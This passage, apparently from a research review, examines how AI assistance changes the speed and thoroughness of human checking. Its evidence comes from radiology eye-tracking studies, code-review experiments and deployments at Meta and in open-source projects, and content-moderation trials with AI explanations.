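When AI filled in the form, novices finished 20 seconds sooner than when they filled it in themselves, mostly because they spent 12.6 fewer seconds searching the X-ray. They looked at the image for half as long but missed about as many findings (36 with AI, 37 without), and their false alarms fell from 291 to 161. When they wrote free text, they looked at each X-ray for 38 seconds, three times as long as with AI.

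Experienced readers looked at the X-ray for about a second longer when the AI had filled in the form, and their total time fell by about five seconds, but neither change was statistically significant. If the saving is real, it came from steps other than looking at the image, such as choosing grades from the lists, and would be harmless. But these readers had less search time to save, because they spent only 7.5 seconds on the image with the empty form, down from 11.9 with free text.

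The order of the sessions makes these results harder to interpret. Everyone used free text first, then the form, then the pre-filled form, always with the same X-rays. By the third session, readers had practised with the form and seen every image twice. Khoobi and colleagues reply that readers got no feedback, that at least two weeks passed between sessions, and that accuracy did not improve between the first two. This makes it unlikely that readers remembered the right answers, but practice can make people faster without making them more accurate. It might also explain why novices sped up more, since they had more to learn.

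*The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, a second eye-tracking study, published in *Investigative Radiology*, found a similar split. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues had six novice residents and six expert chest radiologists read 50 chest X-rays before, during and after using a commercial AI program that marked suspicious areas and gave confidence scores. They divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 squares and recorded the order in which the reader's gaze visited them. They measured how much these sequences differed by counting the squares that must be added, removed or swapped to turn one into another, adjusted for length. A reader who always checks the same regions in the same order gets a low score, which the researchers treat as a sign of systematic viewing.

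Novices' viewing became markedly less systematic with AI and stayed that way after the AI was removed, while experts' viewing did not change significantly. Some of the change during AI use is unsurprising, because the AI's marks are in different places on each X-ray, so anyone who follows them will look in a different order each time. Its persistence afterwards is more worrying for training, although tiredness could have contributed, since the last condition came after the most reading. The score measures the order in which novices looked, not whether they looked at less of the lungs or missed more disease. It therefore supports the idea that AI disrupts novices' search but does not show that AI displaces it.

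### When the draft is wrong

The Aachen readers changed some of the AI's entries, and on balance their changes made the reports worse. The AI alone agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.81. Readers would have matched that by leaving every entry alone, but they reached 0.71. Six of the eight said they had little trust in the AI, and Khoobi and colleagues suggest that calling it a work in progress may have encouraged readers to override it even when it was right.

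The researchers did not analyse the wrong entries separately, so it is still unclear how the readers handled the AI's mistakes. If the AI fills in 100 entries and gets 90 right, a reader who fixes five of the ten mistakes but spoils ten correct entries will finish with 85 correct. A reader who fixes none of the mistakes and spoils five correct entries will get the same overall score.

The pilot study with boxes on chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, shows how much radiologists can differ in their response to the display. It included 12 X-rays with a nodule or mass that the display left unmarked. One of the three radiologists judged only two of these correctly with the display, compared with eight without it, while the other two did slightly better with it. The first radiologist went along with the display on 95% of all X-rays, compared with 71% and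 77% for the others, and was by far the fastest. This radiologist also judged 99% of the correctly marked lesions correctly, and so would have seemed the best at working with AI in a test that used only accurate AI output.

Faster reading does not always mean better reports. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a Technical University of Munich study in which five radiologists read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial systems. With AI, three of them read 6 to 17 seconds faster per case, and four felt more confident. None of the systems consistently improved accuracy, and some combinations of radiologist and system produced more false alarms about nodules and fluid around the lungs, possibly because the radiologists accepted the AI's wrong findings.

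Better explanations may not help readers catch the AI's errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a study of chest imaging published in August 2026 found that when language models gave higher-quality reasons, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions but accepted more incorrect ones. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer of the incorrect ones.

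The most direct test of faulty drafts used CT scans of the chest, which take much longer to read than X-rays. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, used GPT-4 to draft reports for 20 scans and planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. Three readers either corrected these drafts or edited a standard template that described everything as normal. The median time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with the drafts. An independent radiologist checked the final reports. The average error counts imply about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 reports that began as AI drafts and about 11 in the 29 that began as templates.

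This is mildly reassuring, but only about 15 of the reports began as drafts with planted errors, so the study could have missed a serious loss of vigilance. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was real. The highlights prompted readers to check invented findings but not to look for findings the draft had left out, as with unmarked cancers in mammography.

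## Code review that starts from an AI's comments

A programmer who opens a colleague's change for review may now find an AI's comments already attached. She can keep, reword or delete them and add her own, as a radiologist can with a drafted report. Code is well suited to experiments on how such comments affect reviewers, because researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many each reviewer reports. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews, some with AI and some without.

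The rest of the evidence comes mostly from companies and open-source projects, where nobody knows how many faults the code contains. It covers newer AI systems and far more reviews, but most of it measures how quickly reviews finish rather than how closely reviewers read the code.

### An experiment with 48 planted issues

The developers had 11 years of programming experience on average. They reviewed six small programs, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, each in a Java and a Python version. The programs ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Most, such as duplicated code or documentation that contradicted the program, made the code harder to maintain. The others made the program behave incorrectly. In one case, the code converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

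The study had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, developers reviewed the program without AI. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, which had received only a one-sentence request for a detailed code review. In the third, they started from a list of every issue the researchers had planted in the program. The researchers wrote this list themselves, used ChatGPT to reword it, and told the developers it was automatically generated. This "complete list" represents a future AI that finds all the planted issues.

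| Per review | No AI | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time, mean | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Total time, median | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Issues the AI's review contained, mean | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| AI's issues that the reviewer kept, mean | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
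| Reviewer's confidence from 1 to 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Their final reviews were 28 sentences long with GPT-4's comments, compared with 16 without AI, so whoever wrote the code would have had more to read. But the longer reviews contained no more of the planted issues.

The additional issues were mostly less important. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 (not necessary to fix before approval) to 3 (must be fixed). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's low-rated comments missed the base 8 error, praised a method's logic, and suggested adding explanations to code that was already fairly clear.

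GPT-4's review may still have affected how many planted issues reviewers found, even though the medians were equal. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the review barely changed the odds of finding an issue, but the margin of error is wide. If unaided reviewers find half of the planted issues, reviewers who start from GPT-4's comments could find anywhere from about a third to two thirds, given the model's standard error.

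### What reviewers found for themselves

Subtracting the AI-reported issues that reviewers kept from the total in their final reviews gives a rough count of the issues they added. With GPT-4's comments, that is 11.8 − 7.1 = 4.7 issues per review, and with the complete list it is 9.6 − 4.0 = 5.6. Unaided reviewers found 7.7. These counts are calculated from published means, and Tufano and colleagues did not test the differences.

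The lower numbers may not reflect displacement, because reviewers cannot add an issue that is already on the AI's list. With the complete list, this seems to explain the whole difference. The programs contained four planted issues on average and unaided reviewers found about half of them, so about 2 of their 7.7 issues were planted and 5.7 were not. Reviewers with the complete list were given all the planted issues and added 5.6 others, so judging only by these averages, they found about as many further problems as reviewers without a list.

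The result for GPT-4 is harder to interpret because it depends on how many of the issues on GPT-4's list a reviewer would have found alone. If she would have found three, then GPT-4's comments did not reduce the number of other issues she found, which was 4.7. If she would have found none, the comments led her to find about three fewer other issues.

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, yet the median final review contained only 50%. If reviewers had caught half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reading GPT-4's review first biased the reviewers, who then found hardly any more planted issues.

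Alternatively, people and GPT-4 may tend to find the same issues. If GPT-4 had picked out the easy ones, unaided reviewers would have found those and little else, and the final figure would be about 50% even without displacement. The Nottingham mammography study addressed this problem by comparing readers with and without AI on the cancers that the AI missed. Tufano and colleagues do not report this comparison for the issues that GPT-4 missed, so their results are weaker evidence of displacement than the Nottingham ones.

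### Anchoring on the lines the AI marks

The clearest effect was on where reviewers commented. Across the 24 reviews in each condition, they commented on 484 different lines without AI, 371 with GPT-4's review and 407 with the complete list. Tufano and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the comments strongly influenced reviewers, leading them to concentrate on the places the AI had pointed out. Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring, because people's judgements stay close to the starting point they were given.

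However, individual reviewers did not comment on significantly fewer lines when they had AI. The totals fell because reviewers with AI more often commented on the same lines as each other. In the Java version of the number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Three reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments raised only three such issues.

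Some of this overlap is automatic. If two reviewers keep the same AI comment, they have both commented on the same line, which counts once in the total even if both read the whole program carefully. Reviewers also differed a lot in every condition. Of the 484 lines that drew comments without AI, 263 drew none in either AI condition, but about half of the lines that drew comments in each AI condition also drew none in the other conditions.

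This anchoring matters most when several people review the same change. A second reviewer is useful partly because she looks in places the first one neglected, and she will probably do this less if both start from the same AI comments. With a single reviewer, the line counts show no loss of coverage, at least as measured by comments.

Reviewers' attention is uneven even without AI. Tufano and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. In one, by Fregnan and colleagues, 106 participants were more likely to find a bug when its file came early in the list. In the other, by Spadini and colleagues, 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing comments, and the comments helped them find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Pointing reviewers toward a problem can therefore improve their search as well as narrow it.

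Some reviewers notice that an AI's comments draw their attention. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each review two of the company's real pull requests with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The assistant began one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it only answered questions. The researchers designed the question-only version partly in response to Tufano and colleagues' results, hoping that reviewers would examine all the code if the AI had not yet pointed to particular parts of it.

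One developer said that the AI's list of improvements might leave him "a bit colored", because he would focus on those and could miss something else. Still, most participants preferred to get the list first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. They were more inclined to use the question-only version on code they knew well. For small, low-risk changes, one participant intended to let the AI "do most of the work", replacing much of their own reviewing effort.

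Others thought the assistant would make reviews more thorough. One said that a reviewer cannot understand two weeks of someone else's work in 15 minutes, and expected the AI to notice faults that nobody could find in that time. Another thought it would help most in teams where people usually skim a change and approve it. The assistant would not reduce scrutiny much in those teams, because reviewers already give changes so little.

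The WirelessCar study relied on interviews and the researchers' observations, and did not measure review times or count missed faults. It is evidence that reviewers worry about anchoring, but it cannot show how often anchoring happens or whether the question-only version prevents it.

### Why even a complete list saved no time

Reviewers who received every planted issue in advance took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 for those who received nothing. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the researchers excluded 13 of the 72 time records as apparent measurement errors. The experiment therefore does not establish that AI slows reviewers down, but it makes a large time saving unlikely, since both the mean and median times were longer for reviewers who received the issues.

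Part of the explanation is that checking a comment takes much of the same work as writing one. Reviewers with the complete list already had four of the issues in their final reviews written up for them, but they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for unaided reviewers. The other ten minutes of the difference in total time went to reading the code, running the program or other parts of the session.

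A reviewer who reads the AI's comment that the number converter uses base 8 instead of 16 still has to find the line, work out what the function should do and decide whether the comment is right. She no longer has to notice the problem herself, which may have been the hardest part of the review but didn't necessarily take the most time.

She also cannot know whether the list is complete, because an AI that had found only four of ten problems would have given her a list that looked much the same. To save time, she would have to stop searching after checking the four comments. The reviewers evidently kept searching, because they added more than five issues each.

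A list of faults also doesn't explain the program. Rahman and colleagues ranked understanding a change and reasoning about its logic among the most time-consuming activities, and a reviewer needs to do both before she can judge any comment. Tufano and colleagues suggest that this is also why the AI's comments did not make reviewers more confident, and that summaries of the code might help more.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool at Meta that reads a reviewer's comment and drafts a fix for the author to apply. In the first trial, a randomised trial conducted during everyday work in October and November 2024, both the reviewer and the author could see fixes drafted by GPT-4o. Reviewers spent 6.7% longer actively looking at each change, and interviews with engineers suggested this was because reviewers felt obliged to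 check the AI's fix before approving the change.

The team then collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen, so reviewers saw them only if they chose to. In a second trial, active reviewing time was 1.2% higher than without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Authors applied the AI's fixes for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, almost the same as the 10.7% in the first trial.

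This trial is good evidence that people spend time checking AI output because it is in front of them, even when it was meant for someone else. It does not show whether the checking was worthwhile. Code authors applied about as many fixes when reviewers no longer routinely saw them, but Maddila and colleagues did not compare how many of those fixes were faulty.

AI comments can also create work for the author. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that at one company, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced a review bot based on a language model. Developers acted on 73.8% of the bot's comments, so part of the increase may be time that authors spent improving their code. In one project, however, the average fell from about six hours to three. These figures come from before-and-after comparisons of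 elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody was working on the change. They don't measure how long reviewers spent reading or how closely they read.

### How far the GPT-4 results still apply

The programs in the experiment were much simpler than most commercial software. A reviewer could read a whole program in one sitting and needed no specialist knowledge. In a large codebase, where a change can break something in a distant file, an AI that retrieves the relevant code might save reviewers far more searching. It might also lead them to overlook connections to code it failed to retrieve.

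The developers were also new to the code, and some had never used an AI review tool. With practice they might save time by learning which comments to accept at a glance, or they might stop checking the comments altogether. Tufano and colleagues call for longer studies for this reason. They also acknowledge that 24 reviews per condition may be too few to detect real effects.

GPT-4 is old by the standards of late 2026, and its one-sentence prompt gave it little guidance. A current model would probably find many more of the planted issues and raise fewer trivial ones. The finding that AI comments did not increase the number of planted issues found is therefore weak evidence about today's tools.

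The results for the complete list are less dated, because its quality did not depend on GPT-4's ability to find faults. They suggest that a much better AI would raise the share of planted issues in the final review from half to nearly all, without making reviewers faster. Reviewers would become faster only if they checked less, either because they had learned to trust the tool or their employer required less of them. But the list contained no false comments, so the experiment cannot show how reviewers would treat the occasional mistakes of an AI that was nearly always right.

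### Faster decisions in open-source projects

By 2026, many AI reviewers worked as agents, able to fetch other parts of the codebase and run tools before commenting. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviews changed as such systems arrived, using 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects, dating from May 2022 to February 2026. It compares three successive periods in each project: before any generative AI reviewer took part, with simpler language-model reviewers, and with agents.

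Speed was measured as the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed. Projects that gradually adopted AI reviewers started at 8.5 days and were 2.5 days faster in the agent period. Projects that rapidly adopted agents started at 10.4 days and became 4.5 days faster. A third group had used simpler AI reviewers on 91% of pull requests before agents arrived, and its speed did not change significantly in either period.

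This measure depends heavily on the size of the changes. Suppose a team takes two days to decide on a 500-line change, which is four days per thousand lines. If programmers start using AI to write changes twice as long and the team still takes two days, the figure drops to two days per thousand lines. The drop is the same whether the reviewers read twice as fast or half as closely.

Size probably does not explain all of the improvement. In the two groups that became faster, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were also less likely to last more than two days. But these are associations, and teams may have chosen agents for changes that needed little discussion. Pull requests that agents reviewed first were more often routine maintenance than those that only people reviewed.

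The order of comments shows more clearly what the human reviewers did. In the faster kinds of agent review, agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of pull requests by posting a summary of the change, and a person then replied with a single short comment. One of these reviewers could not reproduce the bug the change was supposed to fix but wrote that the change looked "very reasonable", and the project accepted it.

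That example looks like displacement, since the person seems to have relied on the agent's summary and the general appearance of the code. But short comments are generally weak evidence of skimming, and brief exchanges are common without AI too. In the projects that adopted AI reviewers earliest, 61% of the pull requests that only people reviewed during the agent period ended after a two-turn exchange.

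When a person commented first instead and a simpler AI reviewer joined later, the median number of human comments was four, compared with two in reviews without AI, and decisions took longer. The AI may have prompted more discussion, or people may have called on it when a change was already proving difficult.

Zhong and colleagues also counted "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process, and found more of them when AI took part. Most of the increase came from Review Buddies, a smell that applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It was present in 16% of reviews by people alone, 60% of those with language-model reviewers and 53% of those with agents. An AI that comments on every pull request meets this definition automatically, so the measure does not show that reviewers missed any faults. The researchers worry that relying on one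 AI narrows the range of perspectives, which is plausible given how closely reviewers' comments overlapped in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

Code written by AI agents often has no visible human scrutiny to measure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects and found that 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, so the share without human scrutiny is probably lower.

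Neither study can therefore show whether reviewers read the code carefully or only glanced at it. Zhong and colleagues show that decisions became faster in many projects, but their data don't include reading times or the number of faults reviewers missed.

### Warning reviewers about risk

AI can also direct reviewers' attention without writing the review for them. Meta uses a language model to estimate how likely each code change is to cause an incident after release. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials that tested whether this estimate could help get the riskiest changes reviewed more thoroughly.

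The first trial covered the riskiest 5% of changes over five weeks. Half went through the usual process. For the other half, the system assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code and warned the author if they tried to release the change without resolving the risk. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason. The second trial covered the riskiest 2.5% of changes and compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer. The new method favoured people who had recently worked on the same code or with the same author.

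| Relative difference | Additional reviewer vs usual process | New vs old way of choosing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes in the trial | 15,794 | 5,372 |
| Reviewers' active time on the change | +1.0% | +10.8% |
| Comments | +6.2% | Not significant |
| People who commented | +5.6% | +6.2% |
| Changes whose final version was below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% | Not significant |
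| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.1% | Not significant |
| Time from publication to release | +0.5% | Not significant |

These trials came closer to measuring scrutiny than the open-source data did, because Meta's software records how long reviewers actively look at a change. In the first trial, total viewing time rose by only 1%, although the system had added a reviewer. With 5.6% more people commenting, the average time per commenter would have fallen by about 4%. The added reviewer may have spent little time on the change, or the original reviewers may have left some of the work to that person.

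Comments increased more than time did, and comments of at least 200 characters rose by 9%, which suggests a more active discussion. The warning and the additional reviewer were introduced together, so it is unclear which of them caused the change. One would also expect more comments after adding a person to any conversation.

The fall in risk scores is hard to interpret too. Developers could clear the warning and avoid the additional approval by reworking a change until the model rated it less risky. Some presumably made the code safer, but others may only have lowered its score. Paraspatki and colleagues treat the score as a stand-in for quality and do not report whether the changes caused fewer incidents after release.

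In the second trial, the better-chosen reviewers did receive more of the work. They wrote 9.9% more comments and approved 7.8% more changes than reviewers chosen by the old method, and total active reviewing time rose by 10.8%. The increase in time is the best sign in either trial that people examined risky code for longer, but it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) and was one of a dozen measures. Neither the total number of comments nor the final risk scores changed significantly.

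Reviewers who spend more time on code may not be reading it more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 15 seconds or 60% on a complex passage of 25 lines. But their eyes jumped just as far between fixations, which the researchers take to mean that they read no more thoroughly.

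That conclusion depends on the assumption that thorough reading produces shorter jumps. A reviewer who read the same lines twice at her normal pace would look at them for longer without making shorter jumps, and many people would call that closer scrutiny. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not assess whether participants found more of them in the labelled passages, so the experiment cannot show which interpretation is right.

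One experiment on risk warnings did count the faults. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 48 participants a tool called Gherald, which shows how much experience a change's author has with the project and the files, and how often those files and functions have changed or contained bugs. It does not indicate whether the change is faulty or where a fault might be.

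Participants with Gherald judged the riskiness of changes more accurately and found significantly more of the known defects. They also tended to find them sooner, although this difference could be due to chance. Gherald offers evidence without giving a verdict. Unlike GPT-4's comments, it gave reviewers no ready-made issues to accept, so the improvement must have come from their own examination of the code. The two experiments used different code and different participants, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference in their results is due to the form of the help.

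Risk estimates can also free reviewers' time by removing changes from their queue, much as triage would in mammography. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the company's system for doing this. AI had helped double the amount of code in a typical change within a year, and reviewers were falling behind. RADAR approves and releases changes that pass a series of automated checks, including a risk estimate and, for most kinds of change, a review by a language model. It had released more than 331,000 changes by the time the paper was written.

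Changes that RADAR accepted were later undone a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so most of this gap may reflect the selection rather than the quality of its reviews. Adams and colleagues intend the system to shift scarce human attention toward riskier changes. They evaluated whether it works at scale, how strict the risk threshold should be and how much faster changes are released, but not whether people then spend longer examining the risky changes.

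## Professional moderators judging posts with AI explanations

A code review can take most of an hour, but content moderators decide on a post in seconds, hundreds of times a day. Platforms remove the clearest violations automatically and send doubtful posts, user reports and appeals to people. Because moderators judge so many posts, small savings of time and small losses of care on each one add up.

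Most experiments on AI-assisted moderation use crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, instead recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 text posts for hate speech, and the researchers timed every decision.

### Three ways to show a post

The moderators judged 800 posts in each of three settings. In the first, they saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the policy rule that the post had supposedly broken, worded the same way for every post that broke it. In the third, coloured tags marked the relevant words and showed their roles. In a post that calls immigrants parasites, for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

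The explanations imitated AI output, but people had made them. Calabrese and colleagues took them from a public dataset of annotated posts because the best published model for tagging posts this way scored only about 53% on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing tags. They worried that so many mistakes would hide the effect of good explanations.

They then planted errors to simulate a fairly accurate AI. In each setting, 80% of the posts broke the policy and had a correct explanation, 10% broke it but had a wrong explanation, and 10% were acceptable but had an explanation describing a violation. The researchers had about 90% of the posts break the policy because moderators normally check posts that are already under suspicion.

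| Number of moderators (of 25) who | With the policy rule | With tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| became significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| showed no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| became significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
| used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| used them only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| ignored them | 3 | 2 |

Without explanations, moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post, though the fastest averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest 45. The tags reduced the average by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, with a standard error of 0.32 seconds, so the reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance. The policy rule changed the average by only 0.02 seconds. Experienced moderators already know the rules, and most said they looked at the text only when they were unsure.

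The order of the settings varied between moderators, but it still mattered. All three moderators who became slower with the tags had started with them. Nearly half of the moderators said that the posts differed from their usual work in slang or topic, so they probably needed time to adjust. Since slightly more moderators started with the tags than with either of the other settings, this adjustment would make the time saved with tags look a little smaller than it was.

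Accuracy did not change significantly in either setting with explanations.

### Less searching or less thinking

To judge a post, a moderator has to find the words that might break a rule, work out whom they refer to, and decide whether the rule applies in context. The tags do much of the first step and some of the second. A moderator could therefore decide a second faster by finding the offending phrase sooner, while still spending as long as before considering whether the author means it or is quoting someone else.

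The comparison between the two kinds of explanation supports this reading. Both included the verdict that the post broke the policy, but only the tags showed where the problem was and saved time. This evidence is only suggestive, because the policy text also took longer to read, which may have cancelled out any time the verdict saved.

In the survey afterwards, some moderators said they still had to read whole posts to understand the context of the highlighted words. In one planted error, the researchers took a post that quoted an insult against women in order to reject it, and removed the tag that marked the rejection. Someone who read only the tagged words would have called the post hate speech.

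The unchanged accuracy is limited evidence that moderators didn't over-rely on the explanations. Because 90% of the posts broke the policy, a moderator who approved every explanation without reading the post would have scored 90%, close to the best individual score without explanations (92%). When a post broke the policy but its explanation was wrong, a moderator who followed the explanation would still have reached the right verdict, so accuracy on these posts can't reveal over-reliance either.

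The remaining 80 posts in each setting were acceptable, and following the explanation on them led to a mistake. Accuracy on these posts did not change significantly. The 25 moderators made about 2,000 judgements on them per setting, so widespread over-reliance would probably have shown up. This is fairly good evidence that the tags did not replace the moderators' own judgement, at least in a short study in which they knew their times were being recorded.

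However, the explanations never described a bad post as harmless, so Calabrese and colleagues did not test whether moderators miss more bad posts when the AI misses them too. In mammography, readers did worst on cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

### What 1.34 seconds adds up to

Saving 1.34 seconds per post adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts, which take about four hours to judge without help. Given the margin of error, the true saving is probably between 10 and 26 minutes.

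A moderator could use the 18 minutes saved to judge another 64 posts at the faster pace. She could also reinvest them by spending an extra 54 seconds on each of the 20 hardest posts, which would give each one about four times the usual time.

The experiment can't show whether moderators would choose to start on more posts or return to difficult cases, because everyone had a fixed set of posts and could do neither. In ordinary work they may not have that choice anyway, since a platform can raise its targets.

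Moderators may even have used some of the time they saved on easy posts to consider harder ones during the experiment. Suppose the tags saved two seconds on each of 700 easy posts, and moderators spent 3.3 seconds longer on each of the other 100. The average saving would still be 1.34 seconds per post. People take longer over harder moderation choices, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), so separate times for easy and hard posts would help show whether this happened, but Calabrese and colleagues report only the overall effect.

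In everyday moderation, the time saved may be a smaller share of the working day. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an estimate that moderators review 600 to 800 items a day, which allows 36 to 48 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. Those items include images and video, which take longer to review than short texts. If tags saved 1.34 seconds on each of 800 items, they would save about 18 minutes, or less than 4% of the shift.

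### Explanations meant to slow people down

Some researchers blame moderators' mistakes on haste. A moderator in a hurry may let a post through because it contains no slurs, even though it relies on a demeaning stereotype, or block a harmless post because it contains swearing. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that spell out what a post implies. They wanted moderators to reason more deeply, though not necessarily for longer. The explanation for a prejudiced post names the group and the stereotype, while the explanation for a harmless post might be that the author swears without expressing prejudice.

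The researchers divided 454 crowdworkers into four groups and had them all judge the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were not. The first group saw no explanations, the second saw only the name of the group each post supposedly targeted, the third saw full explanations written by GPT-3.5, and the fourth saw explanations written by the researchers.

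The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on the deceptively harmless ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by only 2.4 points, and just 60% of its explanations for those posts were correct. The median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds without explanations to about 15 seconds with either kind, which would add almost an hour over 800 posts.

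The results for participants who saw only the name of the target make it less clear that extra time reflects extra care. They had just one or two extra words to read, yet took four seconds longer than people without help and were no more accurate. More of them called the task mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% of those with full explanations). They seem to have spent the extra time puzzling over the hint.

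Wrong explanations also did harm. GPT-3.5 explained one subtly toxic post as harmless, and 40% of participants judged that post correctly with the explanation, compared with 55% without one. Participants over-relied on the explanation even though people with explanations generally took longer to decide. This is a single post, and a current model would probably make this kind of mistake less often, but it shows that taking longer does not always protect people from a misleading explanation.

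### Tags that took longer to use

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested tags similar to Snapchat's on 100 crowdworkers, who each judged about 63 posts. A model trained on GPT-4o's annotations marked the words that expressed an intent, such as a threat or an insulting comparison. In other settings, the crowdworkers saw a classifier's confidence instead. The researchers also included random versions of both to see whether the content of the help mattered.

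| Help shown | Accuracy | Average time per post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 27.0 s |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 s |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 s |
| AI's confidence | 71% | 31.8 s |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 s |

With the intent tags, moderators took about ten minutes longer per 100 posts and made 12 more correct decisions. With the random tags, they took even longer, and their accuracy did not improve. People evidently try to work out why a word is highlighted, which takes longest when there is no reason, so part of the extra time with any tags is spent checking them.

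Tags made these crowdworkers slower but Snapchat's moderators faster, perhaps because the two groups differed in experience and judged different posts. The Snapchat moderators applied rules they used every day, so a tag could point them to the relevant phrase. The crowdworkers judged posts from a collection that includes a lot of implicit hate speech, and the tags may have drawn their attention to meanings they would otherwise have missed. That would explain both the extra time and the higher accuracy, but no experiment has compared professionals and crowdworkers on the same posts and tags.

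AI can also slow moderators down by hiding information. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite offensive comments in milder words, hoping to protect moderators from distress. Their 80 participants, most of whom had never worked as moderators, each judged 100 comments. Those who saw the original wording took 18 minutes on average, or about 11 seconds per comment. Those who saw the softened version took 26 minutes, and those who could also click to reveal the original took 25.

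Participants said they tried to infer what the author had really written. The researchers suggest that this friction encouraged more careful judgement. The two slower groups did catch somewhat more of the hate speech (67% and 71%, compared with 62%), but these differences were not statistically significant, and overall accuracy was almost the same. Participants also felt just as tired afterwards. The experiment does establish that people spent more time working out what the comments originally said, a task the AI had created.

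### Recommendations from language models

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how long moderators take to decide when given a language model's recommendation. The closest ones tested ordinary users or crowdworkers on related tasks, so there is little direct evidence on how today's models affect how quickly professional moderators work.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. The task requires judgements about short texts similar to those moderators make, though it is not moderation. On the main set of excerpts, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and between 66 and 91 seconds with labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. People who saw suggestions also had to rate how useful the suggestions were, which may account for some or all of the extra time. The suggestions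 didn't save time, but people adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels.

A recommendation can also be faster to use than other forms of help but lead to worse decisions when it is wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and chose which law each post broke. One group received a single AI recommendation with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI. Each assisted participant got correct help with one illegal post and misleading help with another.

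| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, AI right | 204 s | 236 s |
| Chose the right law, AI right | 87% | 82% |
| Chose the right law, AI wrong | 46% | 74% |

The difference in accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance, and the difference in time was at the edge of statistical significance. The gap when the AI was wrong is much clearer. If the accuracy figures are taken at face value, moderators would be more accurate overall with the single recommendation only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

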